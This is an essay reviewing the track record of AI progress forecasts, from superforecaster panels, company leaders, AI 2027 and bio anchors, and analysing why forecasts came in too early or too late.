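He included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists predicted, but the best score reached 94% by September. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro was also well above average and far too low. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, where his median of six hours seemed on track, and on the share of work tasks done with AI. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. These last three forecasts were inside the ranges he had given.

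Mathematics surprised him most. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September 2026. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040.

Todd's ranking is fair for benchmarks and revenue, but he chose the comparisons after seeing the results, and several of them measure the same improvement in mathematics and coding. The ranking also doesn't cover everything people forecast about AI. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judged them right.

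### Company leaders

Todd offers a rule of thumb for company leaders: if they say something will happen in six months, expect it in six to 18. The best source for checking this is *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects dated public statements and grades those that have come due. These are the relevant ones from Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and their companies:

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
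|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Early |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Early |
| Musk, 2025: superintelligence this year or next year "for sure" | End of 2026 | Very probably early |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 | Late |
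| Anthropic, 2025: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, 2025: AGI probably during this president's term | January 2029 | Open |

Amodei's forecast is the only real test of the rule, because it is the only one with a deadline about six months away. Under the rule, it has until September 2026 to come true. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei was roughly right by then if he meant companies like his own, but probably still too early if he meant all code. *2025 in AI predictions* also warns that counting lines is the wrong measure, since a model can write most of them while people do most of the work.

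Musk's forecasts do worse. Even in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 fell just short of Ethan Mollick's definition of AGI, which is a much lower bar than being smarter than any single human. But the rule allows so much extra time that it is hard to prove wrong, and we can't yet use it to reject Musk's 2024 forecast. He made that forecast at least a year before the deadline, and tripling even one year gives him until 2027.

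OpenAI's forecast was an exception because it was too cautious. The company expected very small discoveries in 2026, but its own model solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics that September. None of Altman's personal forecasts on the list has reached its target date.

In 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, thought it likely that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year. Todd names him as one of the few people who saw the progress in mathematics coming, and notes that Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus did correctly predict that no single AI would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

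Most of the forecasts about 2025 graded in *2025 in AI predictions* placed AI milestones too early, which seems to conflict with Todd's finding that almost everyone placed milestones too late. The difference comes largely from who gets quoted. According to the post, people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect the most from AI. Panels such as LEAP also include people who expect much less.

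### Scenarios and annual reports

A scenario makes many connected predictions in the form of a story, usually without probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, before he worked on *AI 2027*. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found it "frighteningly accurate".

The best predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario were about how people would build and use AI. He wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run for longer and work together before answering. He also expected 2026 to be the year when AI assistants finally became useful. Both predictions describe what happened well, and few people were making either in 2021.

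The errors go in both directions. He expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage by 2024, but they ran late and the shortage got worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds, which mostly didn't happen. On the other hand, he expected the American fight with China over chip exports in 2024, but it began in 2022. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

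Kokotajlo also correctly predicted useful agents but was wrong about how labs would train them. He expected them to come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but labs used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He admits that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. Nobody can calculate a score for his predictions because he gave no probabilities or fixed list of questions, and a sympathetic reader could easily remember more of the correct predictions than the wrong ones.

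*AI 2027* contains more numbers, which its writers have used to check its accuracy. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that actual progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The 16 months since publication had therefore brought about 11 to 14 months of the predicted progress. At 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The estimate depends on which predictions they count. They dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench Verified forecast, which had been much too high. Removing a known miss makes the scenario look better, though it is reasonable to stop tracking a prediction once its date has passed. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping software engineers when the scenario began, and counted that against themselves.

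Several events in the scenario hadn't happened either. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026, and the leading American labs had not made themselves secure against their own AI agents. The least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey chosen to measure it. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. Todd notes that it gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

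The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer forecasting record. It ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is 48% fully right, or 57% if the partly right ones get half credit. The latest set did worse, as two were hits, five were partly right and three were misses.

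Its forecasters grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for every verdict and don't edit the original wording, so readers can dispute the grades. They were right more often about what AI companies would do (75% with half credit, up to the 2024 edition) than about investment or geopolitics (38% each). Many of the predictions they missed came true after the deadline. For example, the 2023 edition predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so the hit rate doesn't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if they had thought the events unlikely, but poor if they had thought them nearly certain.

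The table compares the records. "Points" are percentage points on a benchmark.

| Group | Horizon | Questions | Direction and size of error | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind superforecasters, 2021 | 1 year | 2 | Late by 11 and 37 points | Steinhardt, who ran the contest |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Up to 3 years | 4 on AI | Late; gave the results an average chance of 9.7% | Forecasting Research Institute, the organiser |
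| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Up to 3 years | 4 on AI | Late; gave the results an average chance of 24.6% | Forecasting Research Institute, the organiser |
| AI Digest respondents, 2024 | 1 year | 5 benchmarks | Mixed; from 7 points early to 20 points late | Epoch AI, with the organisers |
| AI Digest respondents, 2024 | 1 year | 1 on revenue | Late; about half the true value | Epoch AI, with the organisers |
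| LEAP experts, 2025 | About 5 years | 2 benchmarks | Late; AI passed or matched the 2030 medians 4 to 5 years ahead | Forecasting Research Institute and Todd |
| LEAP superforecasters | To the end of 2026 | 1 on revenue | Late; revenue passed the forecast at least 5 months ahead | Todd |
| Todd, 2025 | Up to 2 years | 5 | 3 within his range, 2 late by at least 30 points | Himself |
| Musk, Amodei and OpenAI | 3 months to 2 years | 4 settled or nearly so | 3 early, 1 late | Mostly *2025 in AI predictions* |
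| "What 2026 Looks Like", 2021 | 5 years | No fixed list | Mixed; early on chip factories, 2 years late on export controls | Kokotajlo and Collier |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 16 months | Several measures | Early; reality moved at 70% to 90% of its pace | Lifland and colleagues, including its writers |
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | 1 year | 69 | 33 hits, 13 partials, 23 misses; the misses often early | Its own authors |

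## Why forecasts miss, and in which direction

Since 2021, most groups of forecasters have predicted benchmark scores that were too low, while company leaders and *AI 2027* have more often predicted developments too early. No single bias explains both errors, although one common mistake can cause either.

### Reading a curve as a straight line

A benchmark score must lie between 0% and 100%, so over time it tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Forecasters can straighten the curve by converting the score p to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p ÷ (1 − p). If the odds double every few months, the log-odds rise in a straight line.

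Todd said one reason his forecasts were low was that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. The exact figure is 18.5%. A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, from 0.0204 to 0.0417, and the same multiplication takes the odds of a 10% score from 0.111 to 0.227, which is a score of 18.5%.

The next table starts at 2% and doubles the odds twice in each row. The last column shows what a forecaster would predict by drawing a straight line through the two previous scores:

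| Doublings of the odds | Actual score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | — |
| 2 | 8% | — |
| 4 | 25% | 13% |
| 6 | 57% | 42% |
| 8 | 84% | 89% |
| 10 | 95% | 111% |

A straight-line forecast predicts milestones too late near the bottom of the curve and too early near the top. Two results described earlier fit this pattern. Scores on FrontierMath started at 2%, and most forecasts for it were too late. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were already at 72% when *AI 2027* predicted 85%, and that forecast was too early.

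A log-odds forecast still depends on the estimated rate of progress. FrontierMath's best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year. Extending that trend in percentage points gives 70% by September 2026, while extending it in log-odds gives 90%, much closer to the actual 94%. But if the starting score is instead the roughly 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, the log-odds method gives only 54%.

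### Expecting the old pace to return

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the two. Over two years, the halfway rate gives a gain of 23 points and the faster rate gives 30, which leaves the forecast almost six months behind the faster pace.

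Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast stayed even closer to the old trend. The longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied a little under 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 hours because recent doublings might have been faster. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the 2025 doubling time at roughly 3.5 months, which would have given about 50 hours. METR estimated 12 hours for a model released in February, and Cotra then guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

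The Redwood post describes similar surprises. Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above its forecaster's expectations. He adjusted his expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded the new ones too. This is weak evidence by itself, because an unbiased forecaster will be surprised in the same direction twice in a row about half the time.

Expecting a fast trend to slow down is often right. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* notes that Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, a pace that would mean 81-fold growth in a year. At that pace, annualised revenue of $47 billion in May would have reached about $200 billion by September, but it was actually around $65 billion. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links faster progress on benchmarks to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. It makes more sense to ask how long labs can keep improving these methods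 than to assume progress will return to its old average rate.

### One wrong input

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the forecast that Davidson later updated, shows how one number can make a forecast badly wrong. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ calculations to train. Cotra made several guesses at how many it would take to train a human-level AI, based on measures such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. She then worked out how long labs would need to reach that average, given the growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

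In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that the strange guesses about brains hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. The growth rates mattered far more. He puts the distance to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold increase. A simplified calculation, starting in 2020 and using growth rates close to those in Davidson's version, shows what each input does:

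| Computing power, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x (assumed) | 1.3x (assumed) | 31 | 2051 |
| 1.9x | 1.7x (the study Cotra started from) | 24 | 2044 |
| 3.6x (actual) | 1.3x | 18 | 2038 |
| 1.9x | 3x (actual) | 16 | 2036 |
| 3.6x | 3x | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the efficiency estimate alone moves the date by 15 years. Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that because she thought researchers could improve faster on narrow, well-defined tests than on the whole problem of building an advanced AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where people haven't yet used up the easy gains. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main one.

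John Crox, whose 2025 report card Alexander uses, put current numbers into Davidson's full model. Faster growth alone moved the date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed, based on judgement rather than measurement, that the AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks. That assumption alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028, and averaging over faster and slower scenarios gave 2030. Alexander attributes the whole change to the growth figures, but they account for only about half of it.

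*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* blames the method instead. If someone multiplies five rough guesses, each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. That is tolerable, but the method only works if every guess has some connection to the truth. One of Cotra's anchors was all the computing done by animal brains during evolution, more than 90% of it by nematode worms. The post also argues that reasoning models changed how progress depends on computing power, so the corrected model may give a plausible date for the wrong reasons.

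That warning about the corrected date is fair, since Crox chose his corrections after seeing how fast AI had improved. But people could have found the bad input in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out how little support it had, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that efficiency would grow faster.

### Ability and use

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. AI had become good at finding certain problems in certain kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, examine patients and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about image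 analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Forecasts of self-driving cars were also too early. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis for 2020. Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each one. These forecasts were wrong partly because they overestimated what the cars would be able to do. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so a car that handles 99.9% of situations is still far from safe enough.

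A benchmark has none of these obstacles. A lab can run the test on the day it finishes a model, and nobody has to license the model, insure it or reorganise a hospital around it. This probably explains much of why forecasts of test scores have been too late, while forecasts about radiologists and cars were too early.

Not all forecasts of use have been too early, though. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Chatbots may have spread faster than driverless cars because an office worker can start using one without asking anybody.

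### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecast with the wrong median can still be useful if its range is wide enough, but many ranges are too narrow. In the 2021 study of Metaculus questions, only two of 16 true values fell between the crowd's quartiles. If the crowd had been well calibrated and the questions unrelated, the chance of two or fewer would have been about 0.2%. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini also found that readers of his website were overconfident when he asked them to forecast AI progress.

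One cause is treating an uncertain input as a known number. Cotra's model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the median date that forecasters gave in early 2026. Hobbhahn had criticised the model for using single values for inputs such as efficiency growth, instead of ranges that could change over time. In the simplified calculation above, letting efficiency grow by anything from 1.3x to 3x a year changes the answer from 2051 to a range of 2036 to 2051.

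Forecasters can also overlook uncertainty in the measurement itself. In January 2026, Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles for the year's longest time horizon were about 15 and 40 hours, a ratio of 2.7. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour model released in February ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A 60% interval, the equivalent of Cotra's range, would have a ratio of roughly three. Measurement error alone could therefore produce a range as wide as hers, before adding any uncertainty about how much AI would improve.

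### Who gains from a forecast

Company leaders have a reason to predict that AGI will come early, because a lab that seems close to it can raise money and hire people more easily. Sceptics can have the opposite incentive. Some have paying readers who want to hear that AI is a bubble, and anyone with a reputation for doubting AI has to admit a mistake when it succeeds.

Forecasters with no product to sell may still avoid dates that sound absurd. Scene Wiki's *Bio Anchors* reproduces Alexander's 2022 discussion of "Platt's law", the half-serious rule that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report put it 32 years away. Matthew Barnett reanalysed past predictions collected by AI Impacts, excluding those beyond 2100, and found that the median prediction was 25 years away.

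A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had largely decided Cotra's answer, and that a better efficiency number would have led her to adjust something else. The commenter didn't accuse her of dishonesty, but noted that she later moved her date earlier as opinion around her shifted the same way, and attributed this more to thinking and discussion than to events. Someone, apparently Alexander, replied that she had little freedom to choose the efficiency number because only one suitable study existed. The commenter answered that her later revision had shortened the forecast by changing several other inputs. This is a good answer, but it only shows that she could have reached an earlier date and doesn't explain why she didn't.

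Incentives can't explain most of the late forecasts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had incentives to be accurate, but their AI forecasts were still very late. Another commenter said that adjusting forecasts for people's supposed motives was easy to justify but "actively misleading", and that track records were a better guide. That seems right, especially since it is easy to invent a motive for an error in either direction.

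### Do the same errors apply to the gap?

Nobody can score a forecast of the gap between weak and strong AI until AI has reached both milestones. The closest substitute is the time between two smaller milestones that AI has already reached. In 2016, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected AI to match the best Putnam contestants in 2050 and to prove publishable theorems in 2060. AI did the first in 2025 and the second in 2026, so the interval was about one year instead of ten. In 2023, the researchers surveyed expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045 and solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2050, and AI did both in 2026. In both surveys, researchers overestimated the time between the milestones as well as the time until the first one.

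This suggests that people who expect AI to reach benchmarks later than it does will also expect too long a gap between weak and strong AI. Davidson's takeoff model involves a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. Without help from AI, that increase would take ten years at the 2.5-fold annual growth he had assumed, but it takes just under four at the actual rate. The low growth assumption made the arrival date too late, and it would plausibly make the gap too long as well.

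However, the survey evidence is thin. Both pairs of milestones come from mathematics, where AI has improved unusually fast, and the comparison leaves out every pair whose second milestone hasn't been reached yet. Errors in the two dates can also cancel out. Someone who expects weak AGI in 2037 and superintelligence in 2040 could be ten years too late on both dates and still be exactly right about the three-year gap.

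The gap also depends on things that one-year benchmark questions don't measure, such as coding uplift. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog was surprised that the *AI 2027* forecast of uplift had scored so badly when AI's coding seemed to have improved faster than expected. The reader pointed out that the data were scarce and that individual engineers had reported speed-ups from 30% to 700%.

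The efficiency of algorithms, the input that made Cotra's forecast wrong, is still hard to estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the AI safety organisation MIRI, estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing ability will fall 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Progress at the frontier may be different, but if computing power kept growing 3.6-fold a year, Davidson's 10,000-fold increase would take 17 months if efficiency there grew 200-fold a year, and almost five years if it grew 2-fold.

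Finally, reaching strong AI may depend on abilities that lag behind coding and mathematics. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* reports that AI's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen. Closing that difference takes five to seven doublings, which is about 19 to 23 months at the 2025 pace of one doubling every 3.5 months, or more than three years at the older pace of one every seven months. If strong AI requires a robot that can build a model Ferrari, the forecasts of self-driving cars, which were too early, may be a better guide to the likely error than the forecasts of FrontierMath, which were too late.
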